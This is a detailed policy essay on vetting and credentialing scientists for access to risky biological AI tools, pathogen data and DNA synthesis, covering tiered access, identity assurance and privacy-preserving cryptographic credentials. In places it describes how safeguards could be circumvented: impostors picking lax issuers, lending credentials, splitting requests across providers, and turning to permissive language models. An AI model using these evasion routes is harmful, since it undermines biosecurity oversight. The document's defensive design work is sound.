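With institutional vouching, the researcher applies to her university's research office, which keeps her file and sends an endorsement, with her declared purpose, to the AI developer and the design tool's host. Feldman and colleagues designed the scheme for AI tools, so the synthesis company would have to decide separately whether to accept the endorsement.

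With a clearinghouse, a researcher sends her file to a common body and tells each company to query that body. The companies learn less about her than they do now, but the clearinghouse learns more than any of them, because it holds her file and can see from the queries which companies she approached and when.

A researcher's application for a government credential would probably go first to her university and then to an agency, which would hold her personal details and perhaps her research plans. AI and DNA synthesis companies would need only the agency's decision and any limits attached to it.

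With a portable credential, a researcher chooses an approved issuer and gives it her file. Each company then checks the credential she presents. If the system is well designed, the issuer does not find out where she uses it.

| Design | Who vets her | What a company receives | Who can refuse her | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional vouching | Her university | Endorsement and declared purpose | University; each company | Published proposal |
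| Clearinghouse or registry | Common body | Answer to a query | Common body; each company | Proposal, with early work on related systems |
| Government credential | Agency, perhaps after her university | Official approval and its limits | Agency, perhaps her university; each company | Published proposal |
| Carried credential | One of several approved issuers | Signed credential | Issuer, though she may try another; each company | Prototype for biological AI and DNA synthesis; related systems in use |

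In all four designs, each company can still refuse a researcher. If a clearinghouse or government agency turns her down, she can only appeal, but with several issuers she could apply to another. An impostor could also do this, and might keep applying until he found the least careful issuer on the list.

Of these designs, institutional vouching is the hardest for scientists outside large institutions, because they would need a university to sponsor them. A clearinghouse or an independent issuer could review them directly, but its staff would have to gather the kind of information that a university already has about its own researchers.

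## What should a credential attest, and how far should other providers trust it?

Whichever body vets Hallam must decide whether to give her a single label, such as "trusted researcher", or make several separate statements that each provider can accept or ignore. GA4GH's Passports use separate statements, called visas. Its *Researcher Identities* lists five kinds, which cover a person's affiliation and role, her status as a researcher, the terms she has accepted, the datasets she may use, and the other accounts that belong to her.

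Separate statements also make it easier to keep a credential current, because the facts change at different speeds. An issuer might make six claims about a researcher:

| Claim | Usual evidence | What makes it out of date | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Official document, matched to the person | Very little, apart from a change of name | Anything about her work |
| Current affiliation | Institutional email; confirmation from the employer | A new job | That the employer knows about the project |
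| Training | Course certificates | Passing the renewal date | Skill or good judgement |
| Biosafety oversight | Committee approval; laboratory inspection | A new organism or a changed protocol | Daily conduct in the laboratory |
| Approved project | Grant; project plan; a colleague who knows the work | The end of the grant or a change of aim | That she will use a tool only for that project |
| Background check | Criminal records; government lists | Any later offence or listing | Danger from someone with no record |

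The word "trained" on a credential means little without the course name and a date. Stanford University lists annual recertification for its bloodborne pathogens course, while University of Alabama staff who ship biological materials must renew their training every three years.

A biosafety committee's approval is more informative, because it usually depends on earlier checks. The University of Alabama's *Project Registration* requires the committee to approve work with biological material before it begins, and approval requires a laboratory inspection within the past year and completed safety training. But a different office handles daily laboratory safety there, so the approval does not show that people in the laboratory follow the rules. Biosafety review also deals mostly with accidents, and a committee may never ask whether someone could misuse a design.

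Some biologists already undergo background checks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) requires an FBI security risk assessment for access to the pathogens and toxins on the US select agent list.

None of the six claims can establish what Hallam will do next. Someone with a genuine passport, a university post and a clean record may later decide to cause harm, or may have intended it all along. Marshall and colleagues write that the obstacles to giving verified scientists wider access to language models include the difficulty of verifying intent and the risk that people will share their credentials. At best, the claims make it harder to lie and help trace anyone who does.

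### Publications as evidence

Publications are attractive evidence because a reviewer can look them up without asking anybody. Srinivasan (2026), in *Locus*, describes a browser tool that compares a customer's published work with the organism whose DNA she has ordered. Like Chew's prototype, it came out of a hackathon, and the test was small. The final version cleared eight of ten established researchers who placed mock orders for material from organisms they study, and flagged nine of ten implausible customers.

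The second result makes the tool look better than it is. The ten implausible customers were public figures from outside biology, whereas a real impostor would probably use a virologist's name, and Srinivasan acknowledges that a stolen identity would pass. The tool returned "unverifiable" for eight of the ten. It would return the same result for an honest company scientist who never publishes and for many new graduates.

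### How sure should the issuer be of her identity?

Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define three identity assurance levels (IALs):

- **IAL1:** The issuer checks details such as the applicant's name and an official identity number against reliable records, and takes steps to link them to the applicant. This is meant to stop automated mass enrolment and invented identities.
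- **IAL2:** The issuer collects more evidence and checks more rigorously that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant, who can still apply remotely. This should stop basic forgeries and the use of stolen documents.
- **IAL3:** A trained agent deals directly with the applicant at a site the issuer controls and records a biometric, such as a facial image. This is meant to stop more sophisticated forgery and deception.

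IAL2 seems a sensible minimum for the riskier biological tools. One determined impostor is a greater threat to a developer of these tools than a thousand automated accounts, and IAL1 mainly defends against automated accounts. IAL3 would be safer still, but it might be impractical for researchers who live far from an enrolment site, so it makes more sense for the few uses where one successful impostor could do enormous damage.

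Temoshok and colleagues also grade the evidence as fair, strong or superior. For evidence to count as superior, the body that issued it must have signed it digitally and confirmed the person's physical existence in an attended session. NIST now accepts a single piece of superior evidence for IAL2, which could spare many applicants a second document.

The guidelines do not cover whether a person is entitled to a service, so a provider still needs the other claims to decide whether to let Hallam design viral proteins.

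### Matching the checks to the tool

The Nuclear Threat Initiative framework, by Carter and Butchello, matches the strictness of user checks to the risk of the tool and the kind of access:

| Risk level | Example of a tool | To download the full model | To use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate user | Anyone |
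| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate user with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4. High | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Legitimate user with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate user with a reason to use the tool |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate if they have a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with an interest in such tools. A user with a reason to use the tool must also pass the firmer checks on identity and scientific standing that Hallam encountered with her design tool, and complete training on misuse if a course exists. A user with a specific project must also show plans for it.

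Above the lowest level, using a model online requires one step less than downloading it, because the host can watch for unusual requests and keep the safeguards in place. Someone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards and share the model with others.

A tool's level depends mainly on how directly it could help with misuse. Carter and Butchello would also consider a higher level if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. But no established method exists for assigning levels, and they found that developers' own assessments had been ad hoc. Two hosts could therefore rate similar tools differently, and "cleared for level 3" would mean different things to each. A credential would work better if it stated which checks the issuer made, so that each host could compare them with its own requirements.

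Developers also need a reason to restrict their tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that these committees now reward open software but mostly do not credit managed access. A laboratory that follows the framework may have to pay for hosting and get less recognition than one that lets anyone download its model.

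### Matching the controls to pathogen data

Someone who cannot get a dangerous model might try to train one. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose controls on the training data. They cite the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2, which performed worse on virus-related tasks because their developers left viral data out of training. When some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

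They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Managed access |
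| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Identity accreditation |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatments | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

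Technical protections also increase with each level, from access logs at BDL-1 to secure computing environments at BDL-3 and above. Despite their name, the levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels. The proposal covers only newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak.

Hallam could encounter the top level in ordinary vaccine research. If she measured how well antibodies bind to altered influenza proteins, her results might show which changes help the virus escape the antibodies. She could need the strictest vetting to obtain another laboratory's data on her own subject, even though she could use a level 2 design tool online without any checks.

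It may be hard to tell which level applies. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research policies for relying on what is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They propose that an expert board turn the definitions into objective rules about virus families, types of data and quantities. They also acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such models work well enough, BDL-1 data could be more dangerous than its level implies.

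### General status or narrow permission?

The simplest portable credential would attest only that Hallam is a genuine scientist and leave everything else to the providers. A GA4GH visa, for instance, can describe its holder as a "bona fide researcher". Such a statement remains true when she changes projects, and any provider can use it. Marshall and colleagues' plan to open dual-use topics to verified scientists works similarly, though it also lets a developer keep questions about select agents restricted even for them.

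A general credential allows more damage than a narrow one if it is misused. A thief who took over Hallam's account could ask for help with any virus from every provider that accepted her credential. If the credential covered only influenza vaccine design and expired with her grant, he would have far fewer options, provided that the providers enforced those limits. The limits would help less if he wanted to work with influenza.

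Narrow permissions are also less portable, as SecureDNA's exemptions show, and they make a researcher who follows an unexpected result into a new area wait for another approval. The US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, who want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body.

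A sensible compromise is to let every provider reuse the claims about Hallam's identity, employment and background, and to put her permission for a particular project, virus and use in a separate statement. Providers would request that statement only for the riskiest activities, such as downloading a level 4 tool, using BDL-3 data or ordering a sequence of concern. Her general status should be enough for an online tool at level 3.

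Providers should also trust each statement only to the extent that its source could know whether it was true. GA4GH requires that anyone relying on a visa be able to establish trust in both the source of the statement and the body that issued the visa. If an issuer copies a certificate from an unknown training company, the issuer's signature is not evidence that the training was good.

### Working out what access she gets

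Hallam's access should be the overlap of what the issuer attested, what she requests and what the provider allows:

access = attested ∩ requested ∩ allowed

The symbol ∩ means that only things found in every set count. Suppose she applies to the host of a protein design tool in December 2026:

| | Issuer attested | Hallam requests | Host allows | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Protein design; gene orders | Protein design | Protein design; structure prediction | Protein design |
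| Virus | Influenza A and B | Influenza A; a coronavirus | Any virus not on the select agent list | Influenza A |
| Form of access | Online | Online; download | Online | Online |
| End date | June 2028 | December 2028 | December 2027 | December 2027 |

The host would have allowed work on the coronavirus, but the issuer never reviewed it, so Hallam does not get access for that work. If she had asked only for the coronavirus, that row would have no overlap and she would get no access at all. Any of the three can narrow her access but cannot widen it alone.

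This only works if everyone uses the same names for organisms. The first version of Srinivasan's tool searched for keywords and cleared only three of the ten established researchers. It failed to verify Christian Drosten, a leading expert on the COVID-19 virus, because his papers used terms such as "betacoronavirus". Results improved when the tool began using a service that labels organisms with standard identification numbers, and credentials should use these numbers too.

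A provider may also change what it allows while the credential stays the same. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading public models in July 2026, weeks after their first test, and found large changes in three. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% on prompts that models should refuse to answer for general users. If a provider's service for vetted users changed as much, Hallam could lose answers she had relied on.

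### Four harder cases

Suppose Hallam, an influenza researcher, wants to use a weakened poxvirus to deliver her vaccine. The claims about her identity, job and background still hold, but her project approval does not cover the new virus. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the US health preparedness agency, explains that biosafety committees or professionals set the safety level for each project, based partly on how the organism causes disease and how much of it is needed to do so. Universities may also want to know about a change in advance. For example, Morgan State University's *MSU Biological Safety Manual and Exposure Control Plan* tells researchers to report changes to the committee before making them.

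Hallam should keep her influenza access and wait for the issuer to add the new virus to her credential by name. Adding "poxviruses" would be much too broad, since the family includes smallpox. Srinivasan's tool charts changes in a researcher's subject and treats a sharp move towards a dangerous pathogen as a possible warning. Such a move may justify a question, but scientists often change subjects, so a system that treated every change as suspicious would mostly flag honest people.

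A computational biologist with no laboratory may have no biosafety approval because he handles nothing that needs it. If every credential required approval, he could not qualify even for tools that run entirely on a computer. Carter and Butchello don't require it for such tools. The issuer should record that he does no laboratory work and limit his credential to computing. If he wants to make one of his designs, a colleague with a laboratory should order the DNA under her own approval.

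He could also work with sensitive data without receiving a copy. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where approved users bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. A host that uses such an environment can worry less about where he keeps his files, but it still has to review the results before he takes them away.

An independent researcher cannot supply an institutional email or an employer's endorsement, so the issuer needs other evidence. Carter and Butchello suggest membership of a relevant group, publications, conference participation or a reasonable explanation of the researcher's circumstances. One of their interviewees wanted a person to judge such evidence rather than automated checks. Temoshok and colleagues similarly allow a trained "trusted referee" to decide the case of an applicant who lacks the usual identity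 documents, and an "applicant reference" to vouch for the person.

Fairness and security are both reasons to accept such evidence. The least restrictive of the 52 language models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse when general users submit them. If careful developers turn away an independent scientist, she can use a model like that instead, perhaps on her own computer, where nobody monitors it.

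Impostors may choose whichever route is easiest. A plausible explanation takes little effort to write, and friends can vouch for each other. Temoshok and colleagues require alternative routes to identity proofing to give comparable assurance overall, and the same rule would be reasonable here. References from two scientists who know her work and have checkable careers might together replace an employer's letter, but not a biosafety committee's approval, because the scientists don't oversee her experiments. Their word could get her access to online tools, but for a gene that needs biosafety approval, she should find a laboratory willing to supervise the work.

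**A vaccine company applies for its whole team.** OpenAI and Anthropic already grant approvals to companies, which is convenient here because 40 employees can share one project review. The issuer can confirm once that the company develops vaccines, has biosafety oversight and has approved the project. The issuer should still verify each person's identity and role, because the team may include a statistician who needs the language model but has no reason to order viral genes.

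Keeping every employee's training record on the credential would be tedious. If a company's 40 employees renewed an annual course on different dates, a renewal would be due about every nine days. The issuer could instead attest that the company has a system for keeping training current and inspect a sample of its records. A synthesis company could ask for an individual's training certificate when an order warranted it.

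## How can a researcher prove vetted status without handing over a personal file?

Once an issuer has reviewed Hallam's file, a provider needs only the issuer's conclusions and some assurance that the issuer reached them and that the person presenting them is Hallam. Cryptography can provide both assurances. It can also hide which other providers she uses, although this makes some kinds of misuse harder to detect.

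### Signing the issuer's conclusions

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign Hallam's credential, the issuer's software computes a signature from the text and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the owner of the private key signed exactly that text. If Hallam changed "influenza" to "coronavirus", the check would fail, and she could not produce a valid new signature without the private key.

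A credential can carry a valid signature and still contain false claims. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) standard format, distinguishes verification from validation. A provider verifies that a credential is authentic and current, then validates the claims against its own rules. If a forged letter had deceived the issuer, Hallam's impostor would hold a credential that passed verification.

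### From the issuer to the provider

Under the W3C model, Hallam might obtain and use a credential as follows:

1. She installs a wallet, which is an app for storing credentials. It creates a key pair for her and sends the public key to the issuer.
2. The issuer reviews her file, writes its conclusions as separate claims, adds her public key and an expiry date, and signs the result.
3. Her wallet stores the signed credential.
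4. When she applies to a provider, it requests the claims it needs and sends a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
5. If she agrees, the wallet assembles those claims into a presentation for that provider and signs it, together with the challenge, using her private key.
6. The provider checks both signatures, the dates and whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. It then applies its own policy.

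A presentation can draw on several credentials, much as a GA4GH Passport combines visas from different organisations. W3C describes presentations as usually short-lived. A provider could record the result of its check and discard the presentation.

Sporny and colleagues encourage issuers to use abstract claims, such as "over 18" instead of a date of birth. The issuer of Hallam's credential could write "influenza A and B" and leave out her unpublished vaccine strategy.

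The mock credential below leaves out the technical fields software uses to interpret it. The last three columns show what Hallam might disclose to each provider.

| Field | Value | AI developer | Design tool host | DNA synthesis company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Example Research Registry | Sees | Sees | Sees |
| Valid until | 30 June 2028 | Sees | Sees | Sees |
| Holder's public key | A long number | Sees | Sees | Sees |
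| Identity check | IAL2 | Sees | Sees | Sees |
| Name | Ruth Hallam | Hidden | Hidden | Sees |
| Employer | Example State University | Sees | Hidden | Sees |
| Research status | Verified life scientist | Sees | Sees | Hidden |
| Approved use | Protein design | Hidden | Sees | Hidden |
| Approved use | Gene orders | Hidden | Hidden | Sees |
| Approved viruses | Influenza A and B | Hidden | Sees | Sees |
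| Biosafety approval | Current | Hidden | Hidden | Sees |

The synthesis company has to send Hallam a parcel, so there is little point in hiding her name from it. An AI developer may also learn her name when her university signs the contract. For these two companies, the main benefit is that neither receives her passport or project plan.

### Hiding claims with salted hashes

An ordinary signature covers the whole document, so Hallam could not delete her name from a signed credential without invalidating the signature. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) describes a format, SD-JWT, that avoids this problem. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a digest. The digest is easy to calculate but practically impossible to turn back into the text.

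Hashing alone would not hide Hallam's employer, because a curious provider could hash the name of every university and look for a match. The issuer therefore adds a random value, called a salt, to each claim:

digest = hash(salt, claim name, claim value)

Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits for each salt. This gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

The issuer signs the list of digests and gives Hallam the claims and salts separately. To show the design tool's host which viruses she may work on, she sends the signed list with the salt, name and value for that claim. The host calculates the digest from those three items and checks that it appears in the list. The other digests look like random characters to the host.

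The issuer must leave visible the fields that providers need to check a credential's validity, such as the expiry date and the holder's key. The issuer's name can also reveal something about the holder. Fett and colleagues give the example of a vaccine credential from a military organisation, which would suggest that its holder serves in the military. A credential from a biodefence agency might reveal more about a scientist's work than she wants a tool host to know. Several issuers could use a common name to avoid this.

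The number of digests can also reveal information. If only researchers with biosafety approval had an eleventh digest, a provider could identify them by counting digests. To prevent this, the issuer can add decoy digests that correspond to no claim.

SD-JWT does not prevent tracking. Hallam sends the same signed list and public key to every provider, so two providers that compare records can tell that they have the same customer, even if she discloses none of the optional claims.

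To prevent such matching, the issuer can give Hallam a batch of credentials with the same claims but different keys and salts, and with dates rounded or slightly randomised. Her wallet presents a new one each time. If she made one presentation a week to each of three providers, she would need 156 credentials a year, which a phone can easily store.

Batches do not protect a researcher from an issuer that cooperates with providers, because the issuer signed every copy and could recognise any that a provider sent back. Fett and colleagues warn that a government issuer might order providers to report what they receive, and that a large commercial issuer might pressure them to do so. This matters for biology because some proposals would make a government agency the issuer.

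### Proving that a signature exists

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Looker, Kalos and colleagues, in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, apply this idea to credentials. The issuer signs all of Hallam's claims together, but she never shows a provider the signature. Her wallet instead proves a statement of this form:

"I know a signature *S* and hidden claims *h* such that *S* is the issuer's valid signature on *h* and the claims I am showing you."

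The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which is developing the specification, says the proof reveals nothing about the hidden claims or the signature. The wallet makes a new, randomised proof for each presentation, so providers cannot match two proofs by comparing them, and the issuer cannot recognise either as Hallam's.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish facts about a claim without revealing its value. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a credential format that supports range and equality proofs. Hallam could use a range proof to show that her approval hasn't expired, without revealing the expiry date. She could use an equality proof to show that her university and the registry had issued credentials to the same person, without disclosing her name.

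The table assumes that the claims Hallam discloses do not identify her.

| Method | Hides unused claims from the provider? | Stops providers from matching her visits? | Stops an issuer and provider from recognising her together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | No | No | No |
| SD-JWT, one credential | Yes | No | No |
| SD-JWT, a new copy each time | Yes | Yes | No |
| BBS proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |

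In a small field, the claims a researcher proves can often identify her even without her name. If Hallam is the only person at her university who heads an influenza vaccine laboratory, her employer and project together identify her. A provider could also recognise her from an account, payment card or internet address. Unlinkable proofs are most useful when many people could truthfully make the same claims, such as "verified life scientist".

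### Tying the credential to its holder

Without further protection, anyone who copied Hallam's credential could present it. A dishonest tool host could use the credential she had shown it to apply to an AI developer in her name.

Holder binding prevents this by tying the credential to a private key in her wallet. In SD-JWT, the wallet signs the provider's challenge, the provider's name, and a hash of the credential and selected claims. The tool host could not reuse that signature with the AI developer, which would send a different challenge and expect its own name.

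The provider must decide in advance to require this proof. If it checked the proof only when the presenter supplied one, a thief could remove the proof and present the credential alone. Fett and colleagues forbid providers to base the decision to require proof on what the presenter sends.

Holder binding shows that someone controls the key, but that person might not be Hallam. She could give her unlocked phone to her postdoc, approve a challenge for a friend in another country, or log in and leave someone else at the keyboard. Requiring a fingerprint at login would make the first harder but do little to prevent the other two.

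In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed a scheme to deter lending, in which a user who lends one credential lets the borrower use all of her credentials. This might discourage Hallam from lending to a stranger. It would be less effective within a laboratory, where people trust each other and are usually trying to save time. Quickly giving the postdoc his own credential, with a suitable scope, would probably prevent more lending.

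Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI agents doing research may also need "cryptographically verifiable reputation and trust" to coordinate. If Hallam let an agent use her key, a provider could not distinguish the agent's requests from hers. The issuer could instead give the agent a separate key and a narrower credential that names her as the responsible person.

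### When privacy hides a pattern

Suppose a vetted researcher decides to misuse his access. He asks a language model about one part of his project, uses two design tools for other parts and divides his gene orders among four synthesis companies. Each of the seven providers sees only requests that look reasonable. If he presented the same credential everywhere, the providers could compare records and notice that the requests came from one person. With unlinkable proofs, he would look like seven different people even if they compared records.

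Full unlinkability can prevent monitoring even within a single company. If a tool host kept no accounts and let users present a new proof for each session, it could not tell whether a hundred suspicious requests came from one user or many, so it could not add up warning signs the way Feldman and colleagues propose. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) recognise in *BBS per Verifier Linkability* that some providers need to track the proofs they receive over time.

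But a credential that everyone can track could produce a detailed record of what scientists are working on. A competitor might use it to infer an unannounced drug programme, and a government might search it for research it dislikes. The safety benefit is also less certain than the loss of privacy, because tracking can catch an attacker only if providers pool their records and someone examines them. Even then, an attacker with accomplices could spread his requests over several genuine credentials.

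**Provider-specific pseudonyms** let a company recognise a returning user without giving her the same label everywhere. The wallet calculates the pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the provider's name:

pseudonym = *F*(secret, provider)

Hallam gets the same pseudonym each time she visits a given host, but an unrelated pseudonym at any other host. A proof sent with the pseudonym shows that she derived it from the secret the issuer signed, so she cannot invent a new one after a ban. But if the issuer knew the secret, it could calculate all her pseudonyms. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) describes an extension that lets an issuer sign a value without seeing it, which would prevent this.

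Such pseudonyms would not expose the attacker who used seven providers. The synthesis companies could instead all use a common name in the calculation, which would let them connect split orders while the AI hosts saw different pseudonyms.

**Identity escrow** allows an escrow agent to identify a user later. When Hallam presents her credential, her wallet encrypts her name so that only the agent can read it, and proves that the encrypted name matches the one in the credential. The provider keeps the encrypted name and asks the agent to decrypt it if there is later evidence of misuse.

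Escrow helps with attribution more than detection, because someone must become suspicious before the agent opens anything. The agent could also identify every user whose encrypted name it obtained, as could a thief or government that gained control of its key.

**Threshold opening** divides that power among several trustees. For example, any three of five might have to agree before anyone can learn a name. The key could be the number *a* in the curve y = a + bx + cx², with each trustee holding one point on the curve. For y = 7 + 3x + 2x², the first three trustees would hold (1, 12), (2, 21) and (3, 34). Three points determine the curve and reveal the 7, but two points fit curves with any value of *a*. Real systems use very large numbers, and the trustees can decrypt a name jointly without assembling the key.

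If each trustee had an independent 2% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of break-ins at three or more of the five would be about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a single agent. The advantage would be much smaller if all five used the same software or answered to the same government. Gathering three approvals also takes time, and the delay could be harmful in an emergency.

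| Arrangement | Can one provider recognise a returning user? | Can providers connect requests across companies? | Who can recover the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credential everywhere | Yes | Yes, if they compare records | Issuer |
| Unlinkable proofs only | No | No | Nobody, from the proofs |
| Provider-specific pseudonyms | Yes | No | Nobody, from the pseudonyms |
| Pseudonym shared within a group | Yes | Within the group | Nobody, from the pseudonym |
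| Identity escrow | Only if combined with a pseudonym | Only after opening | Escrow agent |
| Threshold opening | Only if combined with a pseudonym | Only after opening | Enough trustees acting together |

A good compromise for biology would give each researcher a separate pseudonym at each AI host and a single pseudonym for all synthesis companies. If a provider could show evidence of misuse, threshold opening would let a set number of parties jointly reveal the researcher's identity. This system would still miss someone who spread requests over several AI hosts. For the most dangerous tools, that gap may be unacceptable, and providers could reasonably insist on a name.

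### The KYR-Bio prototype

In Chew's simpler prototype, Know Your Researcher Bio (KYR-Bio), researchers present the same credential to every provider. The provider sees a pseudonym, the approved scope, a trust tier, the expiry date and a fingerprint of the holder's key. Because the key fingerprint is the same everywhere, providers could use it to link a researcher's visits. Linking visits helps detect misuse but gives researchers less privacy than the word "pseudonym" might suggest.

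The prototype has demonstration pages for an AI tool, a synthesis company's checkout and a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Each runs its checks in this order:

1. Is the request in the correct format?
2. Is the issuer's signature valid?
3. Is the issuer on the list of trusted issuers?
4. Does a record of the credential exist?
5. Is the information on its status recent, and is the credential still active?
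6. Is today's date within the credential's period of validity?
7. Does the presenter control the holder's key?
8. Did the issuer approve the requested scope?

A request that fails any of the eight steps is refused. If it passes them all, the provider decides under its own policy whether to allow it, deny it or send it to a human reviewer.

For the seventh check, the challenge applies to only one provider, scope, credential and context, and the presenter can use it only once. This guards against the kind of reuse that Sherman and colleagues found possible with SecureDNA's one-time codes.

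Chew's tests covered four areas:

| Test | Number | What the software had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented applicants | 8 | Send each to the expected kind of review |
| Provider checks | 22 | Allow, deny or refer each request correctly |
| AI assistant | 18 | Refuse improper requests and handle evidence correctly |
| Audit events | 36 | Record decisions without storing forbidden content |

All the tests passed. The invented applicants included a start-up, an independent researcher, a laboratory in the Global South with unusual evidence, and someone whose claims about his organisation were inconsistent. In the provider tests, the software allowed two requests, denied 16 and referred three to a reviewer. It refused the remaining request and warned reviewers of a possible attempt to gain wider access.

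The assistant helps applicants complete their forms and briefs the human reviewers. Its tests checked whether it refused requests to fabricate evidence or predict the chance of approval. They used fixed rules in place of a live language model, so they are weak evidence of how a real assistant would respond to a persistent applicant.

The audit log omits DNA sequences, prompts and reviewers' notes. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. But Chew did not anchor the log to an outside timestamp, so someone who controlled the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate every hash.

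Chew says the results are "not real-world validation". They show that the software followed its own rules in cases its author chose. The tests simulated the holder's proof, although the code also supports real security keys. The tests could not show whether a reviewer would recognise a good forgery or treat an unusual applicant fairly.

### Which parts are ready to use?

An issuer starting in late 2026 could build most of the basic system from finished standards. W3C completed version 2.0 of the data model in May 2025, and its *Verifiable Credentials Overview* lists all but two of the related documents as finished by then. A first draft of version 2.1 followed on 9 April 2026 (Herman, 2026), but issuers don't need to wait for it.

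SD-JWT became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force in November 2025. Chew's references list the OpenID Foundation's protocols for issuing and presenting credentials as final since 2025, while the rules for using SD-JWT in verifiable credentials were still in draft in April 2026.

The more private options are less mature. The tenth revision of the BBS specification, from January 2026, was still a draft and was due to expire in July. Kalos and Bernstein's pseudonym proposal was also still a draft in June. Their blind-signature draft had expired by March, yet Bormann's June proposal still relied on blind BBS signatures. A cautious issuer could start with batches of SD-JWT credentials and add BBS once the specifications are stable.

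Europe's digital identity wallet could eventually put the necessary software on many researchers' phones. The EU's 2024 digital identity regulation requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. The technical framework uses SD-JWT credentials and the format for mobile driving licences. Fett and colleagues note that, with either format, issuers and providers working together can link separate presentations of a credential. A virologist in Europe could use her wallet to prove her identity to an issuer, and possibly to hold the resulting credential. The issuer would still have to examine her project and biosafety approval, and providers outside Europe would have to decide whether to accept the credential.

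## How should a credential expire, be renewed and be withdrawn?

The issuer's signature on Hallam's credential will still pass verification the day after she leaves her university, because it depends only on the signed text. Providers need another way to find out that the text is no longer true.

### Four ways to lose access

- **Expiry** comes on a date that the issuer wrote into the credential. Nobody has to act, and it implies nothing about the holder's conduct.
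- **Suspension** is temporary. The issuer can lift it.
- **Revocation** is permanent. An issuer that revokes by mistake has to issue a new credential.
- **A provider's ban** is one company's decision to stop serving someone. Her credential stays valid everywhere else, unless the company tells the issuer why it acted and the issuer agrees.

The distinction between suspension and revocation comes from *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the W3C standard for publishing the status of credentials. According to the standard, a status describes the credential and may have no bearing on the facts behind it. If Hallam loses her phone, the issuer should revoke the credential stored on it, but she is still a virologist with an approved project. A provider that sees only "revoked" can't tell whether she lost her phone or committed misconduct, so it should not treat the status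 as a finding against her.

### What should prompt a review?

Most of the events that make a credential wrong have nothing to do with wrongdoing. The table suggests a response to each.

| Event | Who usually knows first | Immediate response | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam leaves her post | Employer | Suspend the employment and project credentials | Reissue when a new employer confirms her role |
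| The project ends | Hallam and her funder | Let the permission expire | Review any extension |
| Police charge her with a crime | Police, then perhaps the employer | Review; suspend risky permissions if the charge is relevant | Restore or revoke, depending on the facts |
| Her laboratory loses its biosafety approval | Biosafety committee | Suspend gene orders for everyone in the laboratory | Restore after reapproval |
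| Her use looks suspicious | Provider | Have a person review it, and limit access if necessary | Clear her, narrow her scope or revoke |
| Someone takes over her account | Hallam or the provider | Suspend everything and end open sessions | Revoke the old credential and issue another |

Under the W3C standard, a status applies to a whole credential. If one credential contained both Hallam's identity and her permission for the influenza project, the issuer could not revoke the permission alone. This is another reason to put project permission in a separate credential.

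Suspending researchers for suspicious use calls for the most restraint because, with error rates like those in the BioFirewall test, doing so at every flag would mostly punish honest designers.

Employers may not hear of an arrest unless the employee tells them. The US government uses continuous vetting for people with security clearances, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and other records between formal reviews. The FBI's Rap Back service is narrower. After an authorised body submits someone's fingerprints, the FBI can notify it if that person is later arrested. Similar notices could help an issuer learn of a criminal charge, but they would not reveal that a scientist had changed jobs or begun using a design tool for a new purpose. Since an arrest is not a conviction, a notice should start a review, not automatically revoke the credential.

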